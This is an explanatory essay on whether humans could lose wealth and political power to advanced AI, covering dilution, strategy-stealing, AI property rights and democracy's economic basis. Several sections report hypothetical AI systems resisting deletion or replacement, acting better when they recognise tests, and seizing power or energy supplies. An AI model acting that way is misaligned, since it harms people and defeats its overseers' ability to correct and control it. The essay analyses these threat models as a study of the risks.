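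Drago and Laine expect revolt to become less effective. Fear of an uprising can make even an autocrat generous, but he can return to repression once the danger passes. With advanced AI, he could detect nearly every serious plot, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat an armed crowd. Drago and Laine conclude that only democracies are likely to escape the "intelligence curse", in which institutions stop serving people they do not need.

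### Institutions that outlive their causes

Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can long outlast the conditions that produced them, but they think material incentives matter more in the long run. They cite research by McInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, after which power spread and inequality fell. The historian Ian Morris similarly argues that nearly all farming societies became hierarchical and that industrialisation later favoured freer ones.

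These cases suggest that institutions eventually adapt to what makes a state strong. They are less useful for predicting how soon, because the changes took generations and much else changed along with the technology. If AI advances within years, old institutions might last through the whole transition, or the pressure on them might be much greater than any in the past.

Modern societies also support many people who produce nothing for the market. A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post asks why, if institutions serve people only when they are useful. Another answers that workers care about people who don't work, since they are often relatives. That protection would weaken if machines did the work, but it wouldn't vanish while humans still governed, because legislators have parents and children too. Retired people have also used their votes to defend pensions long after employers stopped needing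 their work, but the states that pay those pensions still need the retirees' children to work.

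## Whether passive owners can keep their share

People could end up owning very little of the economy, even if nobody seizes anything and courts enforce every title, because other owners' wealth could grow faster than theirs. In this process, called dilution, an owner's share of total wealth falls even while her own wealth rises.

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that dilution would happen to humanity as a whole. In his scenario, people own all capital at the start, the law protects them, and AI systems gradually take over the work. He expects people to become much richer over the following decades or centuries while their share of total wealth shrinks towards zero.

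### Why owners might fall behind

Millidge compares future humans with the landed aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who owned most of the capital of their time and controlled politics. The aristocrats also had the money needed to build the new factories, canals and railways. Yet within one or two centuries, their role was minor at best.

One reason he gives is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Farmland earned a steady return. Factories were riskier, but they earned more and their owners could keep building new ones. Today people own houses, company shares and patents, while the most valuable assets of an automated economy may be AI systems, computing power or things nobody has invented yet.

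Passive owners could try to keep their share by buying a little of everything. An index fund does this for companies on a stock exchange, but it misses the young private firms that, as Trammell and Patel note, account for much of the growth. Some of these firms hardly need investors. An early industrialist, for example, could borrow enough for one factory and build the next from its profits, so outsiders had no stake to buy.

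Some of the value that capital produces also goes to the people or machines that use it rather than to its owners. Suppose humans own all the computers and rent them to AI-run firms for $100 an hour each. A firm that can make $150 in that hour keeps $50. To collect that $50, the owners would have to know what every firm could earn and charge each one a different price, which economists call perfect price discrimination. Feudal landlords came close to this, because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield and tenants had few alternatives. But a landlord who knew about wheat couldn't judge what a cotton mill would earn on the same land. If AI systems can keep such gains, they can invest them and build up capital of their own.

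Millidge adds that owners have little control over their companies' managers, so people might lose control of the economy well before they lose their share of it.

### How fast a share shrinks

If newcomers take the same fraction of the original owners' share in every round of growth, then:

share left after n rounds = (1 − fraction lost per round)ⁿ

If each round dilutes owners by 1 percent, they lose half of their original share after about 69 rounds, but at 50 percent a round they have less than 1 percent of it left after seven. Millidge guesses that existing owners now capture less than half of the value that growth creates, so he expects dilution to be quick.

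How quickly the original owners are diluted depends on how long a round lasts. Millidge speaks of "economic generations" but doesn't give their length. Sixty-nine rounds take 69 years if a round is a year, and less than six years if it is a month. The speed also depends on whether newcomers take a share of all wealth or only of newly created wealth. The second is more realistic in a world without theft, and the speed of dilution then depends on growth. Suppose the original owners start with all the wealth, worth 100. Each year, half of the growth on their capital goes to newcomers, who keep all the growth on their own capital.

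| After 20 years | Economy grows 3% a year | Economy grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | 181 | 19,005 |
| Original owners' wealth | 135 | 1,637 |
| Original owners' share | 75% | 9% |

Fast growth makes the owners sixteen times as rich but leaves them with 9 percent of total wealth. Slow growth makes them only a third richer, but they still own three-quarters of the total. Fast growth is better for living standards, but someone who worries about who will control the economy might prefer slow growth.

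The human share of wealth falls to zero only if wealth never flows back from AI systems to humans. If humans lose 1 percent of their wealth to AI systems each round, and AI systems pay 1 percent of theirs to humans in tax, the human share settles at half of all wealth. If the tax is only 0.1 percent, it settles at about 9 percent. Millidge expects human political power to last longer than human economic power, so such a tax is possible in his own scenario.

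### What happened to Britain's landowners

Britain's aristocracy is the main historical evidence for Millidge's argument, and historians disagree about when and why its wealth declined. Lawrence Stone gives the older account in his London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*. Many landed families, especially the less wealthy, suffered a sudden financial collapse between 1875 and 1925. Imports from the Americas lowered British grain and meat prices for some 70 years. Taxes caused the rest of the decline, as the top rate of income tax eventually reached 97.5 percent and death duties 65 percent.

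Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, checked this account against probate records, which state what a person owned at death. They found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet the wealth peers left at death grew faster than inflation and kept pace with national output per person. The decline began only among peers who inherited their titles after the First World War. The government raised the top rate of death duty from 20 to 40 percent in 1920 and to 80 percent by 1950. The average peer's wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century to about £5 million, according to a summary of their research in The Conversation.

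Other rich people's share of wealth fell at the same time. The richest 1 percent of Britons owned about 70 percent of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20 percent in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton conclude that aristocrats became poorer because they were rich, and that owning land had little to do with it. This weakens Millidge's comparison, because if newcomers with factories had outgrown the landowners, the new industrial fortunes should have held up while the old ones shrank. Taxes fell on both kinds of fortune, and their timing matches the decline better.

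The records have large gaps, however. They leave out trusts and gifts, so some of the measured decline is wealth that families had moved to avoid tax. Bond and Morton also exclude land tied up in legal settlements, which covered many of the great estates, so their records are a weak test of whether falling land prices hurt landowners. The records begin in 1858, when Britain had already been industrialising for about a century, and can't show any dilution before then.

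Newcomers do seem to have gained on the old families. The Victorian Web reports that families new to owning country houses overtook old families in building them in the early 1860s, and that old families did less than a quarter of the building after the late 1870s. Bond and Morton's earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), finds that businessmen who received new peerages were much richer than the landed peers. Their arrival raised the average wealth of peers and hid part of the decline between the wars.

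Comparing a peer's wealth with output per person can also hide dilution. If a country's population doubles while the number of old families stays the same, each family can stay as rich relative to the average person even though the families' combined share of the total halves. AI systems could multiply much faster than the Victorian population did.

The richest landowners began moving money into company shares in the 1880s, according to the histories that Bond and Morton review. By the 1920s, land yielded about 3 percent a year and securities 7 to 8 percent. If an owner reinvested all the income, £100 in land would have grown to £181 after 20 years, and £100 in securities at 7.5 percent would have grown to £425. So owners could keep up to some extent without running a factory, provided they sold their land in time and could buy the right assets.

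Losing their share didn't make most peers poor. The median peer in Bond and Morton's records left more than £1 million in 2018 prices in every decade. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* shows that since the 1980s the average estate has recovered to Victorian levels after inflation, but not relative to the rest of the economy. Millidge thinks it is better to be a minor rich person today, with modern medicine, than a powerful lord several centuries ago.

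### Six centuries in Florence

Traces of family wealth can also last for centuries. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared Florence's 1427 tax survey with its 2011 tax records. They had no family trees, so they used surnames. They estimated how rich the people with each surname were in 1427, then tested whether people with the richer surnames are also richer today. The comparison covers about 800 surnames and 52,000 present-day taxpayers.

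People whose surname placed their ancestors at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 have about 12 percent more property wealth today than people whose ancestors were at the 10th percentile. Their earnings are about 5 percent higher. To check whether this was chance, Barone and Mocetti shuffled the surnames among today's taxpayers a million times. Fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles gave a link as strong as the real one.

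Matching families by surname is imprecise, because a family that moved to Florence in 1800 may share a name with an unrelated one from 1427. These false matches probably make the link look weaker than it is, and the link is slightly stronger when rare or typically Florentine names get more weight. But the records can't show what happened to families who left the city or whose names died out.

It is remarkable that any advantage survived six centuries of wars and new governments, but most of it disappeared. The estimated elasticity for wealth is 0.02 to 0.03, which means that if one family was a hundred times as rich as another in 1427, its descendants would be only about 10 to 15 percent richer than the other's today. For even this much to remain, each of about 20 generations must have passed on over 80 percent of its advantage, assuming the fraction was the same each time. Barone and Mocetti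 suggest that this is partly because social mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now.

These studies compare some people's wealth with other people's over time. Florentine fortunes shrank partly because heirs divided them, managed them badly or married outsiders, and other Florentines gained. Wealth stayed with people in both Florence and Britain, whereas Millidge predicts that people will lose it altogether.

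### Who would own the new firms

In the Industrial Revolution, the newcomers were people. If an AI system that cannot own anything founds a new firm, the firm belongs to whoever owns the system. Value would then pass from some humans to others, as when a start-up overtakes an old company. Investors in the old company would lose money, but humanity's share would stay at 100 percent, which isn't the outcome Millidge describes.

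Millidge's argument therefore holds only if AI systems keep what they earn, either because the law allows it or because nobody can stop them. He seems to accept this, since he proposes preventing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction. He sees little commercial reason to build such systems, because companies usually want machines that work for them. He still expects them to appear eventually, through research, mistakes, malicious people, or firms that give their systems a bit more independence each year.

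Mowshowitz thinks that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it. He expects the best returns to go to the systems that somebody has directly or indirectly told to pursue them. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts, whose wealth could grow for centuries, but leave out AI systems, whose wealth could do the same.

How quickly people's share of capital would shrink depends on how much better AI systems are at saving and investing. Suppose people own 90 percent of all capital and AI systems own 10 percent, and both earn 30 percent a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend a tenth of their returns and reinvest the rest. People would still own 85 percent after 20 years and 47 percent after a century. If the AI systems also earned higher returns, people's share would fall much faster.

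### Owners with equally capable agents

Human owners might not need to be clever to keep their share if their AI agents were as capable as anyone else's. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) sets out the premise behind this hope, which is that for any strategy an AI system with its own goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use a comparable one to gain about as much. Suppose such AI systems own 1 percent of everything, and people divide the other 99 percent among 99 groups. If each group does as well as the AI systems, people keep 99 percent.

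The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, and the extra mark would never hurt her. Christiano likewise uses "stealing" to mean copying a rival's methods.

If the assumption holds, most of Millidge's reasons become much weaker. An owner's agent would notice a new kind of capital as early as anyone else's and would find the unlisted firms. Human owners would still lose some value to the AI systems that use their capital, because even equally clever parties don't know everything about each other. But AI systems would lose some value to humans in the same way, since firms working for humans would keep part of what they made with capital rented from AI systems.

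The assumption needs several things to be true at once:

1. People can use AI agents as capable as their rivals'.
2. The agents really work for their owners, even where the owners can't check the work.
3. Size brings no special advantage, so 99 small groups can do what one large rival could.
4. Having to keep humans alive, informed and safe from manipulation costs little.
5. People care about the distant future as much as their rivals do.

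Christiano makes this assumption for the sake of argument and expects it to fail in some ways. An obvious one is that nobody may learn how to make very capable AI systems pursue what their owners want. Christiano worries that even if researchers did learn this, some people would hand their resources to an AI system with other goals because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". He also worries that many people don't understand or care about the long-term future.

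He thinks impatience would give AI systems only a one-time advantage. In the example above, people with 90 percent of the capital might set half of it aside for the distant future and spend the rest. They would then have 45 against the AI systems' 10, or 82 percent of the remaining capital, and could hold that share. This works only if they never live on the money they set aside, because taking out a little each year would gradually shrink their share.

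In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai raises a more basic difficulty. People want AI agents that obey them and accept correction, but an agent that goes along with its owner's mistakes will do worse than an AI system that pursues its own long-term goals without interference. An owner may also be unable to copy a strategy that she can't understand.

Christiano replies that an owner would tell her agent to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, rather than give it a narrow order like "start a car company". The agent would then act on what she would want after careful thought. Dai suspects that this argument uses "obedience" in two senses. An agent that follows narrow instructions is safe because its owner can see what it is doing, but it becomes competitive through broad instructions, which let it do things she would never have thought of. His objection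 seems right for the hardest cases, but ordinary investors already give fund managers broad instructions and judge the results without understanding each trade.

### When the manager is an AI system

Shareholders mostly control a company indirectly. They elect directors, who appoint managers, and they can vote the directors out or sell their shares. They can't order a factory to change what it makes, and they usually know much less about the business than its managers do. Millidge thinks that in practice the rights to vote and sell protect owners mainly against the worst abuses.

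Spreading money across many companies weakens owners' control further. Suppose a pension fund owns 0.1 percent of a company whose managers waste money. Finding the waste would cost $1 million, and stopping it would add $100 million to the company's value. The fund would get only $100,000 of that gain, so it doesn't investigate. Together, the owners would gain $99 million after paying for the investigation, but each would rather somebody else paid. Millidge notes that investors who own a little of everything have little incentive to look closely at any one company.

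AI could reduce this problem. If software can read all of the company's accounts and messages for $10,000, the pension fund gains by checking. Owners could also test an AI manager on thousands of invented situations before appointing it and record everything it did afterwards, which few human executives would tolerate. If they dismissed it, a replacement could start the same day.

But the manager would also become harder to judge. It might recognise a test and behave better than usual. It could work in industries that people barely understand and make decisions in minutes that would take a human board months to review. Millidge expects AI-run companies to coordinate with each other more easily than human-run ones. If the same model ran the company, checked the company's accounts and was the only good candidate to replace the manager, firing the manager would change nothing.

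An owner who still receives her dividend might see no reason to look more closely. But a manager can weaken her position without breaking any law, for instance by keeping profits in the company to expand and telling her that she will earn more later. The manager can also pay suppliers in new shares. If the company issues 1 percent more shares each year and she buys none of them, the fraction she owns halves in about 70 years, even if the company does well and her shares rise in value. The fraction she loses goes to other people if the suppliers are human-owned firms, but it leaves human ownership if they are AI systems that are allowed to hold shares.

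## Whether AI systems should be allowed to own property

Today an AI system can't own shares, or anything else, in its own name, because the law treats it as software that belongs to somebody. As Salib and Goldstein describe in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the owner may therefore copy, change or delete the system and take anything it earns, and the system can't sue a customer who promises to pay it and then refuses.

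Companies, charities and governments can own factories, patents and land even though they have no body or mind of their own. Lawyers call them legal persons. What they own normally benefits people, such as the shareholders who receive a company's profits. If a legislature made AI systems legal persons too, part of what machines produce could go to owners with no human beneficiaries.

### Forms that come close

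In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way for an AI system to come close to owning property without a new statute. It uses the limited liability company, an American business form whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. A founder sets up a company with herself as the only member, gives it some money, and signs an agreement that commits it to do whatever a program decides. Then she resigns as a member. If the company survives her departure, it still has a bank account and can sign contracts, but no person has a claim to its profits.

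A company without owners may not survive. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days unless its operating agreement provides otherwise, and a court might decide that no legislature meant to allow a company without owners. Wyoming and Tennessee let software govern some companies (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026), but governing a company is not the same as owning it.

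A trust separates control of property from its benefits. A trustee holds the legal title and must use the property for a beneficiary, such as an orphaned child. A private trust normally needs a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court. An English judge explained in 1804 that a court can order a trustee to do her duty only if she owes it to somebody. If nobody could go to court, the trustee could spend the money on herself.

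Charitable trusts are an exception, because a public official can enforce them. Many American states also allow trusts for a private purpose, if the trust document or a court appoints someone to enforce them. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted, suggests a limit of 21 years for such trusts, but Delaware and some other states let them run indefinitely. An engineer might therefore be able to leave $1 million to keep a particular AI system running. The trustee would pay for the electricity, and the enforcer could sue if she didn't. The system would benefit from the money but not control it. In Bayern's company, by contrast, software controls the money and nobody has a legal right to benefit from it.

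Software might also earn money after people lose track of who owns it. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays for its own servers. It would keep running even if the record of its ownership disappeared. Owners usually identify themselves to collect their profits, which lets tax offices find them, but anonymous payments might let owners collect profits without identifying themselves.

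Suppose an owned service prepares tax returns for $40 each, at a cost of $30, and pays a quarter of its profit in tax. It keeps $7.50 per return. An untaxed rival can charge $37.50 and keep the same amount. Customers would gradually switch to the cheaper service, and the state would lose revenue.

Fagan would apply old rules of property law to this. If investigators can trace the software to somebody, that person owns it and what it produces, much as a farmer owns her cow's calves. If they can't, the first party to access and take control of it becomes its owner, and the state could offer a bounty when the capture costs more than the software is worth. These rules would return stray income to taxpayers, but they would also favour whoever is best at capturing software, which may well mean large technology companies.

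### Laws that rule out AI personhood

Some American states have decided against legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. These laws stop an AI system from owning property, because only a human or legal person can own something. But they don't clearly stop Bayern's company, because the company is the legal person and the software only decides what the company does.

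House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers. A ban in one state would have limited effect, however, because American states generally recognise companies formed in other states.

### Trade instead of conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want AI systems to own property mainly because they think it would make people safer. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans and have some goals that their owners don't share. An owner has good reason to replace such a system with one that shares more of her goals. The system has good reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once she has deleted it. It also expects the government to take her side, which gives it a reason to disempower people in general.

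Salib and Goldstein illustrate the conflict with made-up payoffs. Humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI systems attack | AI systems don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans don't attack | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If both sides stay peaceful, each gets 3,000. But each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Against a peaceful opponent it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000, and against an aggressor it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't help, because the winner of the war could abolish the court meant to enforce it.

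However, a court can enforce small contracts. Suppose a company pays an AI system in computing time to design a vaccine, and each gains 3 from the deal. Without a court, the company could take the vaccine, refuse to pay, and gain 5. The system would expect this and not design the vaccine. If a court makes the company pay damages, cheating gains it only 2, so both sides keep their word and can trade again. After 1,667 such deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start.

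An AI system needs property rights to keep the computing time it earns, because its owner could otherwise take it. It also needs the right to sue for damage, or people could force it to work by threatening to destroy it.

The result depends heavily on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein do not discount later gains (give them less weight than earlier ones), and write that doing so would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal counts for 0.06 percent less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth exactly 5,000 (3 divided by 0.0006). With any larger discount, no number of deals is enough to make peace preferable. Parties that trade daily could discount the future by almost 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, but parties that trade monthly could discount it by only about 0.7 percent.

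Even very patient traders might fight, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. People would give something up by doing so, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

Evidence from India and Israel suggests that trade reduces conflict between groups of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in each case had similar abilities, and neither could easily replace the other with machines.

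People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. They accept that AI systems can copy themselves, but argue that the copies still need chips and energy. In their example, an AI system wants to find as many prime numbers as it can. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers instead of using chips to control repair robots. If it is short of energy, people are a burden, because robots could do the same work with less energy than people need to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that the system would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

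A lasting peace could also leave people with little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so it prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If AI systems had a 95 percent chance of winning instead, they could expect 76 percent and humans 4 percent. A peaceful division might then leave humans with between 4 and 24 percent.

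For these reasons, Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have only some of the rights that people have. They would not let these systems copy themselves freely, improve themselves without oversight or keep all their activities private. AI systems might also have to report how they use computing power and stay out of politics and the arms trade. They argue that property makes such duties easier to enforce, because a court can fine a system that owns something. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote, and point out that foreign companies have secure property without voting.

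### Whether people would be richer

Goldstein and Salib also claim that these rights would raise human living standards. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they compare AI systems that can't keep their earnings to serfs and slaves. Such workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and they can't move to where their work is most valuable. Goldstein and Salib cite research showing that Russia's GDP rose by nearly 18 percent when it abolished serfdom. They doubt that OpenAI would let its best model do research for its competitor Anthropic, even if the model would be more useful there.

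One weakness of the comparison with serfs is that serfs wanted things for themselves, while developers try to decide what an AI system wants. A system that only wants to do its job well needs no wage. Goldstein and Salib reply that nobody knows how to reliably give systems the goals developers intend, and that today's systems already adjust their work to suit their own goals. The economic case for AI ownership will therefore weaken as developers get better at this training.

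The two admit that AI owners would use resources that people could have used. They suppose that AI systems end up consuming half of everything, in which case people gain once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI ownership. If AI ownership raised growth from 5 to 7 percent a year, reaching that point would take about 37 years.

But the example assumes that people's share stays at half. If their share fell by 2 percent each year, their income would grow by slightly less than 5 percent a year, so they would never make up the loss. Mowshowitz expects the share to fall to zero. Goldstein and Salib answer that governments can tax large fortunes, whether humans or AI systems own them, and redistribute the money.

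### Companies that people own and AI systems run

With the law professor Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have also proposed an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and people would own. They want to address the problem that when one of many AI agents causes harm, people may be unable to tell which agent did it or whom it worked for. A public register would record the A-corp's human owners, and the A-corp could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its AI manager would hold a digital key proving that it may act for the A-corp, and could give other AI systems narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps. This would rule out a company like Bayern's, which has no human owner.

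The profits of an A-corp belong to its human owners, who could take out all its money as dividends and close it. The proposal relies on AI systems obeying the law to protect assets they need for their own goals, but they have less reason to protect assets the owner could remove at any time. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might choose to pay its AI systems a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets as they like.

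They also consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that the income from automated work has to go somewhere, and that without A-corps it may well go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, or to everyone as a universal basic income. They add that taxes might discourage work less among AI systems than among people, who may choose more leisure when tax takes more of their pay.

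But taxes could still discourage the human owners from investing. Since anyone who wants an A-corp has to pay for its computers and AI systems, the people who already own most capital would probably own most A-corps too. Arbel and colleagues expect voters to correct this, and to restrict A-corps in other ways if necessary. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would keep that power once the state no longer needed them.

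### Who would receive the income

Suppose AI-run businesses earn 1,000 a year and the state takes 20 percent of all income, whoever receives it. Under limited ownership, people own the businesses but let AI systems use a tenth of the earnings for their own goals, as an A-corp might. Under full ownership, AI systems own the businesses and pay a fifth of the earnings to their developers. Goldstein and Salib suggest such a payment so that companies would still have a reason to develop AI.

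| | Human owners and developers | AI systems | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI ownership | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Limited ownership | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Full ownership | 160 | 640 | 200 |

AI ownership could be bad for humanity as a whole and still good for people who own nothing. A family without shares depends on the 200 in tax revenue, which is the same in all three cases. If full ownership doubled the economy, tax revenue would rise to 400 and the family could be better off. But human owners and developers would receive 320 instead of 800, so all humans together would have 720 instead of 1,000, even if the state spent all its revenue on them.

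That depends on AI owners paying their taxes as reliably as human owners would. They might be easier to tax, because they couldn't vote and the law could forbid them to fund politicians. But they might be harder to tax, because software can move its work to another country in seconds, and Fagan's newsletter shows how the software could become untraceable.

AI owners might also spend their money differently from human owners. Rich people hire gardeners and musicians, while an AI system might spend everything on chips and electricity. That could push up electricity prices, and the family without shares could then lose some of what it gained from higher tax revenue to higher energy bills.

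A ban on AI ownership is also easier to reverse than a grant. A legislature can lift a ban at any time, but taking property back from AI systems that already owned much of the economy would be a huge expropriation, which by Assadi's reasoning might frighten human owners too. Salib and Goldstein accept that early rights could be hard to withdraw, but they expect that people would unite to withdraw them if AI systems tried to seize power and failed. This would be harder if AI systems owned the data centres by then.

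## Whether governments provide for people whose work they do not need

A family with no stake in the machines would depend on the government to pass on some of its tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a government would keep doing so once it no longer needed the family's work. No government has been in that position yet, but some are partway there. Oil exporters can fund themselves without most of their people's work, and rich democracies support millions of people who will never work again. The history of voting also matters because it may explain why rulers who held all the power agreed to share it.

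### Why the rich shared the vote

During the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who governed most Western countries gave the vote to poorer men, who later taxed the rich more heavily. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did this to prevent revolution. Paying the poor would have cost the rich less, but the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue after the unrest died down. Once they could vote, the poor could set taxes themselves instead of trusting the rich to keep paying.

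A simplified version of their model shows when payments are enough. Suppose 80 percent of people are poor and earn 10 a year, and the rest are rich and earn 110. The state can tax everyone at up to 50 percent and share the revenue equally, but at higher rates people would move their wealth into activities that it can't tax. A revolution would destroy 60 percent of the economy and give the poor what remained.

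| | Poor person's yearly income | Rich person's yearly income |
|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | 10 | 110 |
| Maximum redistribution | 20 | 70 |
| After a revolution | 15 | 0 |

The poor can revolt successfully only in some years, such as after a lost war. If the rich keep power, they will share their income in those years and stop in all others. Suppose the poor receive 20 in a year when a revolt could succeed and 10 in any other year, while revolting would give them 15 every year. If a revolt could succeed in only one year in ten, the poor can expect 20 now but an average of 11 a year afterwards, so they do better to revolt. The rich can prevent this only by extending the vote, which guarantees the poor 20 every year. If a revolt could succeed in nine years out of ten, the poor can expect an average of 19 without the vote, and the rich can stay in power.

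A constant threat of revolution makes democracy less likely, because it makes the government's promises to keep paying people believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got Bismarck's welfare programmes but no real democracy until 1919. Workers in Britain and France were less organised and got the vote earlier.

The rich in this model don't need the poor to work for them, because everyone's income comes from their own wealth and skills. The poor have influence only because they can revolt. By this theory, a government that no longer needed people's work would still have to share with them as long as they could overthrow it.

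British history fits the theory fairly well. Riots broke out repeatedly between 1811 and 1830, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More riots preceded the 1867 act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Revolution in one country may also have made governments elsewhere fear it. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

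Some historians think instead that British parties extended the vote to win new supporters. But the 1867 act, which the Conservatives passed, increased the number of voters by 145 percent in towns and only 45 percent in the countryside, where the party was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election. Other historians credit Enlightenment ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that these ideas had spread across Europe long before Swedish and German elites conceded the vote.

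They accept that changing values did more than the threat of revolution to win British women the vote, since the suffragettes posed no serious threat of that kind. They think this doesn't damage the theory, because votes for women moved little money from rich to poor. The case suggests that a group can gain rights from people it couldn't overthrow, at least when those rights cost little. But Britain also needed women's work, so their position is only partly comparable to that of people in an automated economy.

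Governments have sometimes given poor people assets instead of the vote. Fearing communist unrest, South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Neither became democratic until much later. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a large enough transfer lets poor families build up wealth, which makes later unrest milder. A family that owns land also keeps it after the danger to the government has passed, whereas the government can stop a monthly payment.

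### How automation could reverse this

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asks what would happen to democracy if human labour lost nearly all its value. He draws on the work of Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that industrialisation made the rich less afraid of democracy. Workers couldn't usefully divide a car factory among themselves the way peasants could divide a lord's estate, and the factory's owner could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from the schools that voters wanted. Refusing reform became more dangerous too, because workers lived close together in cities and governments relied on mass armies.

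Garfinkel expects automation to undo much of this. Rulers would have less reason to fear strikes or fund schools, as Kulveit and colleagues later argued too. Voters might also demand much more redistribution, since most would live on welfare and nobody could claim to have earned a fortune by working.

Garfinkel adds that nearly all states of the past 5,000 years were dictatorships, and that the democracies of ancient Greece died out after a few centuries. He considers a major decline of democracy more likely than not. The historical record is weak evidence for such a decline, because some trends last. Christianity and Islam, for example, have kept their gains for well over a thousand years. Garfinkel also concedes that the economic theory ignores culture and fails to explain many cases.

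Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves another gap in the argument because it assumes that people who have the vote never lose it. Their reason is that voters are hard to exclude once political parties exist. Automation could therefore threaten an established democracy only if it also made it easy to take votes away or ignore them. Robot police might do that, since they wouldn't side with the voters.

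If revolts always fail, the rich in the example can go back to the division in the first row of the table, which gives them 110 and the poor 10. But suppose the economy also grows twentyfold and all the growth goes to the rich. Giving every poor person 20 a year would then cost less than 3 percent of total income. A ruler could easily afford this, but would have no reason to pay without at least a little goodwill.

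Trammell and Patel think redistribution will become easier as long as democracy lasts. Voters won't need to let people keep large earnings to encourage hard work, and people tend to see income from inherited wealth as less fair than wages. Nearly the same facts worry Garfinkel, because they make voters more likely to favor heavy taxes and so give the rich a stronger reason to get rid of voting before that happens.

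The rich might be willing to pay a 3 percent tax forever if voters could commit to never raising it, but voters who set the tax can always raise it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, describes such commitment problems as a reason rulers keep institutions that are bad for society as a whole. So a government might refuse to share even if sharing would cost it very little.

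von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that modern democracy arose under unusual conditions that may not last. The Princeton political scientist Boix sees a particular danger for emerging economies, which may lose factories to rich countries before they reach the prosperity and equality that help keep democracies stable.

### What oil does to democracy

A government that sells oil can raise a lot of money with few workers and hardly any taxes. If governments answer only to people they depend on, oil states should be less democratic than others.

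In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a state's oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its level of democracy five years later, scored from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's earlier democracy score. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Crops need many more workers and bring governments less money, so one would expect this difference if governments' dependence on people matters.

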